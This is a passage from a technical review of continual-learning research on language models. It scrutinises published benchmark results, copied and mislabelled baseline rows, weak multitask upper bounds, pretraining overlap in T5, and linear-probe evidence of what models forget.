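| O-LoRA at rank 8 | One half of each adapter, for the penalty | 70 MB |
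| EWC on all parameters | An old value and an importance estimate for each parameter | 6 GB |

The better argument for replay-free methods is that privacy rules or contracts may forbid keeping old text. Where that is the case, replay isn't an option at any price. Where it isn't, a fair comparison should give both methods the same:

- training examples for each new task, and the same validation labels, including any from old tasks
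- total computation, counting replayed and generated examples, penalties and any updates at test time
- storage limit in bytes, covering old texts, adapters, prompts and importance estimates
- number of candidate settings, chosen by a rule that uses no later tasks

Equal computation is the easiest of these to get wrong, because replay normally adds updates. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) keeps computation equal with "compute-equivalent replay", which removes one new token for each replayed one. If a model without replay trains on 100 billion new tokens, a model with 5 per cent replay trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

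On a classification task with 1,000 examples, the same rule would leave 950 new examples and 50 old ones. With only 20 examples per class, dropping new data could do real harm, so it would make more sense to keep all the new examples and use the replay-free method's extra updates for another partial pass over them.

*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a protocol that sets some tasks aside for tuning and allows repeated passes over them. The model sees the remaining tasks only once, and the reported scores come only from those. A fifteen-task benchmark could use three tasks for tuning and twelve for testing. The three tuning tasks would need to cover different skills, since a penalty strength that suits three sentiment datasets may not suit WiC.

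## Baselines, upper bounds and figures copied between papers

Most papers compare a new method with three reference scores. Sequential fine-tuning serves as the lower bound because it does nothing to prevent forgetting. Per-task fine-tuning gives each dataset its own model, so the tasks can neither interfere with nor help one another, and researchers treat a higher score as a sign that knowledge transferred between tasks. Multitask training serves as the upper bound. Each reference score comes from a particular training run, and if that run went badly, the methods compared with it look better than they should.

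### Floors and ceilings

Methods that protect old tasks sometimes score below plain fine-tuning, which is meant to be the lower bound. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained GPT-2 on five tasks in sequence, including question answering and writing database queries. Plain fine-tuning averaged 51.5, while MAS, a regularization method related to EWC, averaged 49.5.

Baselines without protection against forgetting can also be trained in different ways. On the four-dataset benchmark, Wang and colleagues list 28.5 for training all parameters in sequence, 43.7 for training a single adapter, and 66.4 for adding a new adapter for each task. O-LoRA's 75.8 is therefore an improvement of 47, 32 or 9 points, depending on the baseline. The 9-point improvement is the most informative, because those two methods differ only in O-LoRA's penalty on overlapping adapters.

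*Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (Holla et al., 2020) gives the usual argument for treating multitask training as an upper bound. Multitask training can draw examples from all tasks at random and go over them several times, so a continual learner, which can't, should do no better. This is true of the best achievable scores, because someone who has all the data can always choose to present it one task at a time. But a published multitask score comes from one set of settings and may be well below the best achievable.

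On the fifteen-dataset benchmark with T5-large, Progressive Prompts scored 79.5 and multitask training 76.3. The table gives each method's lead over multitask training in points, calculated from the averages reported by Razdaibiedina and colleagues.

| Model and method | 20 per class | 200 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, Progressive Prompts | +5.5 | +6.2 | +3.2 |
| T5, separate prompt per task | −0.9 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
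| T5, per-task fine-tuning | −2.5 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| BERT, Progressive Prompts | −3.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| BERT, separate prompt per task | −6.3 | −5.3 | −2.7 |
| BERT, per-task fine-tuning | −3.7 | −9.3 | −6.8 |

Multitask training is an upper bound in all of the BERT results but not in most of the T5 results. Progressive Prompts is told which task each example belongs to, and the multitask runs used batches of 2 examples instead of 8 because of memory limits. Either difference could account for a few points. Separately fine-tuned T5 models also beat multitask training with 1,000 examples per class, so the 3.2-point lead of Progressive Prompts is poor evidence that learning tasks in sequence is better than learning them together.

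Qin and Joty also treat multitask training as an upper bound. They trained one soft prompt on all four datasets at once, and it scored 76.1 on the combined test set. With the same weighting, the four soft prompts they trained on the same model, one per dataset, would score about 80.0, four points above that upper bound.

In another experiment, the model learned summarization, news classification and name labelling in three runs with different training examples. Multitask prompt tuning, the intended upper bound, scored 24.2, 23.4 and 11.5 on summarization, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, while LFPT5 scored between 22.8 and 25.5. LFPT5 scored about twice as high as the upper bound in the third run, but only because the multitask run had gone wrong.

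A low upper bound can also make a method seem to have nearly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues report that O-LoRA's performance gets closer to that of multitask training as models get larger.

| Model | O-LoRA | Multitask training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 74.7 | 78.5 | 3.8 |
| T5-large | 75.8 | 80.0 | 4.2 |
| T5-XL | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 1.0 |

LLaMA-7B has the smallest gap between its O-LoRA and multitask scores, but its multitask score is also the lowest, below even that of the far smaller T5-base. Its O-LoRA score is 2.5 points lower than T5-XL's. Its small gap is probably due more to a weak multitask run than to better retention.

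A more reliable upper bound for each dataset would be the better of the per-task and multitask scores, with both models tuned as carefully as the new method.

### The model that failed to learn DBpedia

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite MbPA++'s ten-point lead over separate models as evidence of positive transfer, but that lead depends on one of those models, the DBpedia model, which scored 30.5. Wang, Mehta and colleagues later retrained the separate models and trained their own version of MbPA++. The MbPA++ columns are averages over the four task orders.

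| Dataset | Separate models, 2019 | MbPA++, 2019 | Separate models, 2020 | MbPA++, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Yelp | 50.7 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| Amazon | 60.1 | 55.1 | 61.8 | 57.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 68.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 68.3 |
| DBpedia | 30.5 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| All five | 60.7 | 70.6 | 78.3 | 75.3 |
| Without DBpedia | 68.3 | 64.3 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

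Without DBpedia, MbPA++'s original advantage over separate models becomes a four-point deficit. It did worse than the separate model on each of the other four datasets in all four task orders. In the 2020 scores, where the separate DBpedia model works, separate models score three points higher than MbPA++ and one point higher than Meta-MbPA, the improved method.

The question-answering results in the 2019 paper had already suggested this. No baseline failed, and MbPA++ scored 62.0, compared with 66.0 for separate models.

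The same problem appears in the task order that ends with DBpedia. The unprotected model scored 8.1 on DBpedia, barely better than guessing, while replay scored only 33.4 and A-GEM 56.9. In the other three orders, where at least one more dataset followed DBpedia, replay finished with 75.0 to 95.4 on it and A-GEM with 80.1 to 96.0.

The low scores occur when DBpedia is the last or only dataset the model trains on. The training examples may have been grouped by class, though this is a guess. The model would then finish on the last few classes and predict those for every input, and replaying some mixed examples later would correct this. Grouping would also fit the multitask model's 95.9, since multitask training shuffles the data. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues don't give a cause, and neither do Wang, Mehta and colleagues, whose unprotected model scored 99.1 on DBpedia in the same position.

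Sun and colleagues then drew a second doubtful conclusion from the 30.5. They printed it without comment beside their own GPT-2 score of 99.1, and wrote that GPT-2 beat the BERT model "by a large margin" on text classification. GPT-2 averaged 79.5 on the five datasets, 19 points more than the 2019 BERT models but only 1.2 more than the 2020 ones. GPT-2 was also trained for nine passes over each dataset, and nearly all of the 1.2-point lead comes from Yelp.

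### Rerunning the baselines

When Wang, Mehta and colleagues reran the five-dataset benchmark, the weakest methods' scores rose most, so MbPA++'s lead over replay fell from 12.8 points to 6.2. In the dataset order ending with DBpedia, the lead fell from 26.1 points to 1.5.

Sun and colleagues also reran MbPA++, with different settings, and got 74.2. Their own method, LAMOL, scored 76.5, so it led MbPA++ by 5.8 points on the published figures and by 2.3 on the rerun. LAMOL also receives task identifiers, which MbPA++ does not. Holla and colleagues suspect that part of MbPA++'s improvement in this rerun came from a different replay schedule. Still, two groups working separately got scores within about a point of each other, both about four points above the original, so the published 70.6 probably understates MbPA++'s performance.

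Mixing copied and rerun scores in one table can reverse a ranking. In the 2019 paper, A-GEM averaged 66.9 and replay 57.8. Wang, Mehta and colleagues copied the A-GEM score, clearly marking it as copied, but reran replay and got 69.1. A-GEM therefore went from nine points ahead of replay in the first table to two points behind in the second.

When Holla and colleagues reran A-GEM, it gave only a small gain over unprotected training, while replay improved the score greatly. They checked how often A-GEM had to correct an update and found that it often behaved much like ordinary training. Replay therefore seems better than A-GEM on this benchmark, but why A-GEM did so well in the original experiments remains unexplained.

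Per-task baselines vary just as much. For separately fine-tuned BERT-base models on the five datasets, three papers report scores of 60.7, 73.9 and 78.3. Progressive Prompts scored 77.9 with BERT, which is 17 points above the first baseline, 4 above the second and 0.4 below the third. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the 73.9 from their own table. That is the natural choice, but their 4-point lead could disappear if the separate models were better trained.

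### Copied rows

Copying a baseline from an earlier paper saves computation, and does little harm if the data, the model and the scoring are the same. Razdaibiedina and colleagues mark the scores they took from others. But one set of scores changed its name on the way. These are the originals, from Qin and Joty's experiments with 16 examples per class:

| Training in sequence | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
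|---|---|---|---|---|
| One soft prompt, model frozen | 18.9 | 24.9 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| All parameters | 32.5 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| All parameters, with EWC | 39.0 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 40.6 |

Razdaibiedina and colleagues list the first row as "Finetune", which they define as training all the model's parameters, but the second row is the one that fits this definition. They took their EWC scores from the third row. As a result, EWC appears to improve on unprotected training by 12 points, when the original improvement was half a point.

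Qin and Joty also computed the copied scores on a pooled test set, whereas Razdaibiedina and colleagues averaged the four accuracies. Averaged the same way, LFPT5 would score 46.4 instead of 52.7, and Progressive Prompts' lead would grow from the published 22 points to about 29.

Many of these scores reappear in the O-LoRA paper. The table compares that paper's baselines with those of Razdaibiedina and colleagues on the same task orders. The fifteen-dataset rows use their results for 1,000 examples per class.

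| Baseline on T5-large | Razdaibiedina and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets: sequential fine-tuning | 18.9, 24.9, 41.7 | 18.9, 24.9, 41.7 | None |
| Four datasets: per-task fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | None |
| Four datasets: Progressive Prompts | 75.2, 75.0, 75.1 | 75.2, 75.0, 75.1 | None |
| Four datasets: EWC | 39.0, 38.0, 44.8 | 48.7, 47.7, 54.5 | +9.7 in every order |
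| Four datasets: replay | 35.4, 37.1, 41.5 | 55.2, 56.9, 61.3 | +19.8 in every order |
| Four datasets: LFPT5 | 47.6, 52.6, 57.9 | 67.6, 72.6, 77.9 | +20.0 in every order |
| Fifteen datasets: sequential fine-tuning | 7.4, 7.4, 7.5 | 7.4, 7.4, 7.5 | None |
| Fifteen datasets: per-task fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | None |
| Fifteen datasets: LFPT5 | 70.4, 68.2, 69.1 | 70.4, 68.2, 69.1 | None |
| Fifteen datasets: replay | 55.2, 54.8, 53.3 | 55.0, 54.6, 53.1 | −0.2 in every order |
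| Fifteen datasets: Progressive Prompts | 79.5, 79.1, 79.8 | 78.0, 77.7, 77.9 | −1.5, −1.4, −1.9 |

Wang and colleagues don't mark any row as copied, and describe all their results as averages of three runs.

The identical four-dataset rows matter most because they come from few-shot experiments. The "sequential fine-tuning" row is Qin and Joty's soft prompt, trained on 528 examples, while O-LoRA seems to have been trained on about 29,000. The gap between that row's 28.5 and O-LoRA's 75.8 therefore reflects differences in the amount of training data, the scoring and the trainable parameters, as well as the method.

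The per-task score of 70.0 has similar problems. Wang and colleagues argue that O-LoRA must be using knowledge from earlier tasks, because it scores well above separately trained models. But O-LoRA had 50 times as much data as those few-shot models, so it should beat them even without transfer. The 70.0 is also very close to 70.06, the average of Qin and Joty's four separately fine-tuned T5 models, though Razdaibiedina and colleagues don't mark it as theirs. If it does come from there, it includes another baseline that partly failed. Fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers gave an accuracy of 50.1 with a spread of 21.8 points between runs, whereas a soft prompt reached 65.7 with a spread of 2. With 65.7 for Yahoo, the average would be 74.0.

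The rows with a constant change are stranger. In four rows, the differences between task orders match the earlier paper's to a tenth of a point. If Wang and colleagues had rerun EWC, replay and LFPT5, each order's score would very probably have changed by a somewhat different amount. A switch from pooled to plain averages doesn't explain the match either, because it would change LFPT5's three scores by −2.0, −3.5 and −13.5. Wang and colleagues don't explain the shifts, and the cause is unknown.

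Two claims in the paper's text fit the older LFPT5 scores better than the printed ones: that O-LoRA wins on every order of the four-dataset benchmark, as already mentioned, and that it improves on LFPT5 by "over 24%". Its average lead in the table is 3.1 points. Against the older scores, it would win on all three orders, with an average lead of 23.1 points. Until someone runs LFPT5 on O-LoRA's training files, the two methods can't be soundly compared on these four datasets, and that includes the earlier comparison by task order.

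The scores in the last row of the table (78.0, 77.7 and 77.9) exactly match those from a different experiment, Progressive Prompts with BERT on the five-dataset benchmark, in the orders that Razdaibiedina and colleagues number 4, 5 and 6. In the O-LoRA paper, 4, 5 and 6 are the fifteen-dataset orders. Confusing the two numberings would produce this row, but the paper doesn't document where the scores came from. The effect is small but changes a ranking. Progressive Prompts is just below per-task fine-tuning (78.1) with the score of 77.9, but above it with the T5 score of 79.5.

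Reported averages also need checking. For a single soft prompt trained on all fifteen tasks with 1,000 examples per class, Razdaibiedina and colleagues report scores of 8.2, 8.7 and 7.9 for the three task orders but a mean of 10.9, whereas those three scores average 8.3.

O-LoRA's lead over a single unprotected adapter was much smaller in newer experiments with a different model. In O-LoRA's own paper, which used T5, the lead was 32 points on the standard benchmark and 68 on the fifteen datasets. In Qiao and Mahdavi's experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, it was 1.2 and 4.8 points. The models differ, so this doesn't prove the T5 scores wrong, but a paper using a newer model can't copy the old scores as its lower bound.

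If a paper doesn't use 16 examples per class but reports 18.9, 24.9 and 41.7 for sequential training, or 70.0 for per-task training, readers can recognise those rows as borrowed. Authors have little reason to borrow the per-task row in particular, because training fifteen separate models takes about as many updates as one run through the fifteen-task sequence, and the result can be reused for every task order.

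## What the pretrained model already knew and what it loses

A falling score on an old task doesn't show what the model has lost. The model may have been able to do the task before training on the sequence began, and it may retain most of what the task requires even after it starts answering incorrectly.

### Labelled tasks in T5's pretraining

Google pretrained T5 mostly by having it fill gaps in web text. Google also mixed in labelled tasks for the final models, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5. The *Models* page in the documentation for T5X, a library that runs these models, lists GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD among those tasks and states that the later version 1.1 trained on web text alone. Unlike the original, version 1.1 needs fine-tuning before it can be used on a task, according to Hugging Face's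 *Transformers documentation*.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the original T5 on the fifteen-dataset benchmark because other researchers had found prompt training less stable with version 1.1. The original T5 had already trained on nine of the fifteen datasets, which come from GLUE or SuperGLUE and make up 60 per cent of the average score. The published list of its training datasets doesn't include IMDB or the five review and topic datasets, so the four-dataset benchmark seems to avoid this overlap.

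T5-large trained for about a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. The training mixture counted the web text as 8.66 million examples and sampled the labelled datasets in proportion to their size, with a cap on the largest. If the labelled datasets contributed about four million examples in total (a rough estimate), the model trained on each example more than a hundred times. The benchmark then presents MNLI as a new task, with at most 3,000 training examples.

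Prior training on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on it. T5-small scored 46.0 on COPA, worse than guessing, even after further fine-tuning on it. A new prompt also doesn't always recover what the model learned. With five examples per class, a soft prompt for T5-large nearly matched its full-data score on QQP but fell 35 points short on SST-2, though both datasets were in the pretraining mixture. The prompt may have matched the pretraining format more closely for QQP than for SST-2.

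Prior exposure probably helps some methods more than others. Prompt methods freeze T5, so they keep whatever it learned about the nine tasks, while sequential fine-tuning can overwrite it. This may partly explain why Progressive Prompts beats multitask training on T5 but not on BERT, whose pretraining used no labelled tasks. Running the same sequence on T5 version 1.1 would test this directly, though the stability problem would complicate the test.

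Instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned on large collections of tasks written as instructions, have a similar problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *TRACE* that the datasets of the five-task and fifteen-task benchmarks are now part of one such collection, Flan, and that their wide use makes them "less suitable as CL benchmarks for LLMs". In the paper's introduction they are more cautious, saying only that some of the datasets appeared in instruction-tuning sets and that models "may have already learned these tasks". Several of them also worked on O-LoRA, which they tested on the same datasets. Exposure depends on the model. Flan-T5 was trained on the Flan collection, but the developers of many chat models haven't published a full list of training data.

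### What is left to learn

Without any fine-tuning, the best models in the AI-CROWD study scored 91.3 per cent on AG News and 96.1 on IMDB, and GPT-5.1 scored 98.7 on DBpedia. "Zero-shot" here means only that nobody trained the models on these datasets for the experiment, so they may have seen the data in pretraining. Either way, they have only about four points left to gain on AG News and less than one on DBpedia. There should be more to learn on Yahoo Answers and the five-star reviews, where the labels are harder to infer from the text.

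Average accuracy hides this. Suppose a model scores 89 on AG News before any training, 94 just after learning it and 90 at the end of the sequence. The final 90 looks like good retention, and backward transfer is a mild −4. But the model gained five points from training and kept one of them. A more informative measure is the share of the gain that survives:

(final accuracy − accuracy before training) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy before training)

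In this example it is 20 per cent. The measure becomes unstable when the gain is small, as it would be on DBpedia. It also needs a fair starting score. A model that knows the topics but answers "technology" where the dataset wants "Sci/Tech" would score low before training, and learning the label words would then count as learning the task. Giving the model a list of permitted answers before and after training would mostly avoid this.

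### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's internal representations still carry the information that a task requires. The researcher discards the trained model's classifier head, freezes the rest of the model and uses it to turn each labelled text into a list of numbers (768 for BERT-base). The researcher fits a new linear layer to predict the labels from those numbers, and measures its accuracy on test texts. Because a linear layer can only add up weighted inputs, its accuracy depends mostly on the information that the frozen model supplies.

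Tao and colleagues probed BERT and ten other pretrained models on the five-dataset benchmark. They trained each model on all five datasets in sequence without replay, in each of the four usual orders, and then fitted a new head for each dataset using all 115,000 of its training examples. For comparison, they also probed each model before any fine-tuning and fully fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset. The figures below are averages over the five datasets, calculated from the paper's appendix, and the third column also averages over the four orders.

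| Model | Probe before any fine-tuning, % | Probe after the whole sequence, % | Separate fine-tuning, % | Share of the gain kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 56.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 52 |
| BERT-base | 60.7 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 84 |
| BERT-large | 48.6 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 94 |
| GPT-2 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 78 |
| BART | 59.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 94 |

In the results of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, sequentially trained BERT-base averages 18.4 per cent with its original shared head. With new heads it averages 76.0 per cent, about 58 points higher. But 42 of those points are not evidence of memory, because a BERT that was never trained on any of the datasets reaches 60.7 per cent with new heads. Fine-tuning on each dataset separately raises that baseline by another 18 points. The sequentially trained model with new heads scores about 15 points above the baseline, 3 fewer than separate fine-tuning.

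Most of the fall on this benchmark comes from the head, and only a small part comes from damage to the encoder. The split is approximate because the 18.4 comes from different training runs, and a later replication got 37.8. Besides repairing the old heads, new heads also give the model the task identity, since each one covers a single dataset.

The probe also uses a lot of old data, which a continual learner isn't supposed to have. The separate-head experiment by Hussain and colleagues avoids this problem because they fitted each head once, during the sequence, and never retrained it. Their model scored 72.7 on the order that starts with Yelp and ends with Yahoo Answers, compared with an average of 75.9 for Tao and colleagues' freshly fitted heads. The old heads therefore still fitted the changed encoder fairly well, and the recovery doesn't depend on relearning the tasks from old data.

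### Real losses in the encoder

Losses on individual datasets can be larger than the average over all five. When the models were trained on DBpedia, then Yahoo Answers, then AG News, Amazon and Yelp, all eleven lost accuracy on Yahoo Answers, by between 3 and 18 points compared with separate fine-tuning. BERT-base fell from 75.1 to 64.4. Its probe score before fine-tuning was 51.2, so it lost 45 per cent of what fine-tuning had added, while BERT-tiny lost 81 per cent.

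BERT-base kept nearly all of its gain on DBpedia, which came first in the same order, scoring 99.0 against 99.3 for separate fine-tuning. The number of tasks that follow a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much the encoder loses. Yahoo's broad, overlapping categories may depend on finer distinctions that later training erases more easily.

The scores for Amazon and Yelp are also weak evidence of retention, because training on either one restores performance on the other. In the task order that ends with Yelp, BERT-base scores 61.8 on Amazon, almost the same as with separate fine-tuning. In the order that ends with Amazon and then Yahoo Answers, it scores 56.8.

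Tao and colleagues distinguish intra-task forgetting, where the model can no longer tell apart the classes of one old dataset, from inter-task forgetting, where it confuses texts from different datasets. They trained BERT on AG News and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews. The representations of news items rotated into the region that Amazon reviews occupied, so the shared head classified the news items as reviews. But items that had been neighbours within a news class mostly stayed close to each other. The correlation between an item's position and its neighbours' positions was at least 0.72 for three of the four classes, but only about 0.5 for the fourth.

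This explains why replay works so quickly. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues replayed 100 old examples after every 10,000 new ones, which is only four updates at their batch size, hardly enough to learn four topics and fourteen categories from scratch. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, replay turned the representations of news items back towards the head's existing vectors for them.

### High probe scores without anything to remember

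A model can get a high probe score on a task it never trained on. Zheng and colleagues found this in *Learn or Recall?* (2023) with CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant that they split into fifteen tasks of ten request types each. They fitted one probe to all 150 types, so unlike Tao and colleagues' separate heads, it also had to tell the tasks apart.

As Pythia-410m learned the tasks in sequence, its ordinary accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 10. The probe's accuracy on all fifteen tasks was high after the first task and hardly changed afterwards. At that point the model had trained on only one of the fifteen, so the score can't reflect memory of the other fourteen. Zheng and colleagues got a different result on FewRel, where a model names the relation between two people, places or things. The table gives final accuracy when the model must choose among all classes,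 followed by the probe's accuracy. LAMOL replays examples that the model generates itself, and SEQ\* is their baseline.

| Method | CLINC150, final | CLINC150, probe | FewRel, final | FewRel, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | – | 91.1 | – | 52.2 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 9.3 | 91.1 | 13.4 | 77.4 |
| LAMOL, with task-specific tokens | 43.4 | 91.3 | 28.4 | 81.5 |
| SEQ\*, with reserved outputs | 84.5 | 91.1 | 62.0 | 77.5 |

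(The appendix gives 12.3 instead of 9.3 for sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

On CLINC150, the methods differ by up to 75 points in final accuracy, but the quality of their representations is almost the same. The encoder learned nothing measurable from the task sequence, so a method could only preserve the link from representation to label. On FewRel, training improved the representations by 25 points, and LAMOL's were 4 points better than those of sequential fine-tuning. SEQ\* had worse representations than LAMOL but more than twice its final accuracy, so ranking methods by final accuracy would misidentify which one learned the most about relations.

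A model can get a high probe score without pretraining. Randomly initialised models did so on CLINC150, though not on the harder FewRel. A probe can learn an easy task from almost any set of features, so every probing result needs to include the score before training.

Some probing studies find the encoder less resilient. Zheng and colleagues cite Davari and colleagues (2022), who found substantial drift in representations, and Wu and colleagues (2021), who found forgetting in BERT's middle and top layers. The measured loss also depends on the type of probe. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a trained linear layer scored higher than a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average representation, so using the second type would make the model appear to have lost more.

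### A baseline that freezes the model

If the encoder already has most of what it needs, a method can simply leave it alone. SEQ\* does this in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model briefly on the first task, then freeze it.
2. Give each later task its own new class vectors, and freeze them once the model has learned the task.
3. If the model must choose among all classes and has no stored old examples, score classes by the angle between vectors.
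4. Optionally, reserve outputs for future classes during the first task.

Zheng and colleagues compared SEQ\* with six other methods on Pythia-410m, without stored examples. SEQ\* trains only 10,240 parameters for each CLINC150 task after the first, compared with about 400 million for the other methods, and takes 24 minutes instead of 68 to 199. The topic set combines AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers, minus three Yahoo categories that overlap with AG News. The researchers shuffled the remaining 25 classes into five tasks, so a task can contain classes from more than one dataset.

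| Dataset | Best of the six other methods, % | SEQ\*, % | SEQ\* with reserved outputs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic set | 74.5 (LAMOL) | 50.8 | 70.6 |
| CLINC150 | 47.1 (PCLL) | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Banking77 | 57.0 (LAMOL) | 53.8 | 67.1 |
| FewRel | 37.1 (L2KD) | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| TACRED | 32.7 (LAMOL) | 36.6 | 44.3 |

SEQ\* wins on four of the five datasets with reserved outputs and on three without them. The comparison without reserved outputs is fairer when the number of classes isn't known in advance. In both versions, SEQ\* loses on the topic set, the only one built from the standard benchmarks' datasets. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet", since a method that freezes old class vectors can't later move the boundary between them. LAMOL can still adjust that boundary because it trains on generated old examples alongside the new ones.

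Freezing also fails on some models. On CLINC150 with the smallest GPT-2, SEQ\* scored 4.6 per cent, while a method with a separate adapter for each task scored 71.6. With GPT-2 large, SEQ\* scored 73.0 and the adapter method 70.4. Methods designed for T5 can also do badly on other models. LFPT5 scored 16.8 on the topic set because Pythia didn't learn to generate usable examples from a soft prompt. Progressive Prompts, given the task identity, scored 57.9 on CLINC150 with Pythia-410m but 94.8 with BERT-large.

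SEQ\* is still a useful baseline. If a method that updates the whole model doesn't beat a frozen one, there is little reason to think the updates taught the model anything it needed.

### Forgetting that reverses

Probes require labelled data from the old tasks, so a probe may have learned the task itself. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. Zheng and colleagues invented people for their 2025 experiment because real datasets may overlap with pretraining data or with one another. Recall of the original people fell to about 10 per cent, but brief retraining on half of them restored accuracy on the other half to at least 96 per cent.

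They then tested whether existing methods prevent this kind of loss. The table includes only runs in which the model correctly answered more than 99 per cent of the questions about the new people.

| Method | Accuracy on the original people, % |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 |
| EWC | 13.5 |
| LAMOL | 18.9 |
| Subtracting the early weight changes | 22.6 |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2 |
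| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9 |

The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Later steps moved in almost perpendicular directions. EWC did little because its importance estimates were only weakly related to where these changes occurred. LAMOL was limited by its generated examples, fewer than 20 per cent of which were valid, distinct and correct. Even the best of these methods stayed far below the 96 per cent that retraining could recover, so in every case final accuracy understated what the model knew.

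Freezing layers has drawbacks when the new tasks bring new knowledge. On the TRACE benchmark, freezing the bottom three layers of a Llama 3 model raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2, but it lowered the success rate from 62.5 to 53.8 when the task was to insert new facts into the same model.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model, on new facts whose answers didn't overlap with those of facts it already knew. One run used invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and another used real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs. In the run with invented people, it recovered as training on the new facts continued, then slowly declined. It never recovered in the run with real products.

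For each weight matrix, they then removed the change along the single direction in which the matrix had changed most. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a change of the same size along a random direction had no effect. The edit used no old examples, so the model can't have relearned the old facts from it. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

Palit and colleagues attribute the difference between the runs to how well the new questions predict their answers. A product's type is evidence of its maker, so a general shift towards the new answers stays useful and training never reverses it. Randomly assigned employers can't be predicted this way, so the model has to learn each one separately. If this is right, text classification should resemble the product run, since the text of a review or news item always gives evidence about its label. Knowledge of an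 old task would then stay hidden until something restored access to it. This extrapolates from facts to classification, and the evidence from a pretrained model comes from one model and two kinds of facts that also differ in other ways.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that fine-tuning aligns a model with a task only in the first few tokens of its answer. Small changes to those tokens can then ruin performance, and retraining only the output layers can restore it. Classification answers are often only a few tokens long, so on these benchmarks such changes would affect the entire answer.

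### Does it matter if only the answer is wrong?

For BERT on the five-dataset benchmark, the evidence supports the view that scores mostly reflect the loss of the link between representation and answer. For T5 on the fifteen datasets, the evidence is indirect. The near-zero scores and wrong label words are consistent with this view, but they don't show how much the representations kept. The view clearly doesn't hold in general. Representations for Yahoo Answers were damaged in every model that Tao and colleagues tested, small models lost far more than large ones, and knowledge of the invented facts eroded slowly even when access returned. Luo and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained for ten passes over each task, lost at least 24 points even though it had the task identity.

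Another reason so little knowledge disappears is that the datasets require little that the pretrained model lacks, so it gains little new knowledge that it could forget. A finding that BERT can still sort news items is therefore weak evidence that a model would retain a new tax code or the rules of an unfamiliar programming language.

Users see only a model's output. A model that labels a restaurant review "sports" has failed them, even if a probe on its representations would do well. A probe also needs labelled examples and someone who knows which task to fit it for. By this standard, ordinary accuracy is the right measure, and a method that preserves only the link between representations and answers has solved the user's problem.

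That is a good reason to keep reporting ordinary accuracy, but how hard a failure is to repair still depends on its cause. For BERT, keeping the old class vectors for all 38 labels takes about 29,000 numbers, or 117 kilobytes, and works if the task is known. For a generator, listing the permitted answers in the prompt takes even less storage. Neither would recover the 11 points that BERT-base lost on Yahoo Answers, which would take replay or retraining. A paper that claims to preserve knowledge should therefore show that its method beats sequential fine-tuning on probe score as well as on the written answers.

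## Benchmarks designed to avoid these problems

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the five-dataset and fifteen-dataset benchmarks. Most of them repair one or two faults and keep the rest.

### True-or-false statements

Hussain and colleagues removed the shared classifier head by turning every task into a true-or-false question. BERT reads a text and a statement about it, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. For WiC, the statement might be that a word has the same sense in both sentences. They made false statements by inserting a wrong label or, in tagging tasks, changing some of the tags.

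Recasting classification as judging whether statements are true or false removes the competition between classes. Training BERT on a news article labelled "politics" no longer trains it to reject the label "negative" for that article, because "negative" has no output of its own. But accuracy on these judgements isn't comparable with ordinary classification accuracy. Sorting a text into one of DBpedia's fourteen categories could take fourteen judgements, and because most of the statements are false, a model that always answers "false" scores above 50 per cent.

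The format doesn't hide the task identity, because a statement about word senses can only come from WiC, however it is worded. Hussain and colleagues' conclusions held when they varied the wording of the statements more, but this is still the task-incremental setting under van de Ven and colleagues' definitions, much as it is with O-LoRA's prompts.

Their specialised sequences are a clearer improvement, because each one changes a single property:

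- the amount of data, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples from each of five datasets
- the number of tasks, with ten datasets instead of five
- the kind of text or the language, while the task stays the same
- linguistic complexity, rising from part-of-speech tagging to relations between named things

More data reduced forgetting, but the gap to multitask training stayed about the same. Training on simple tasks before complex ones didn't prevent forgetting.

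The paper also proposes a new score, the area under the lifelong test curve. It tests the model on all tasks after every 500 training examples, including tasks the model hasn't reached yet, and averages the results over all of training. This penalises a model whose performance collapses halfway through training and then recovers, whereas final accuracy does not.

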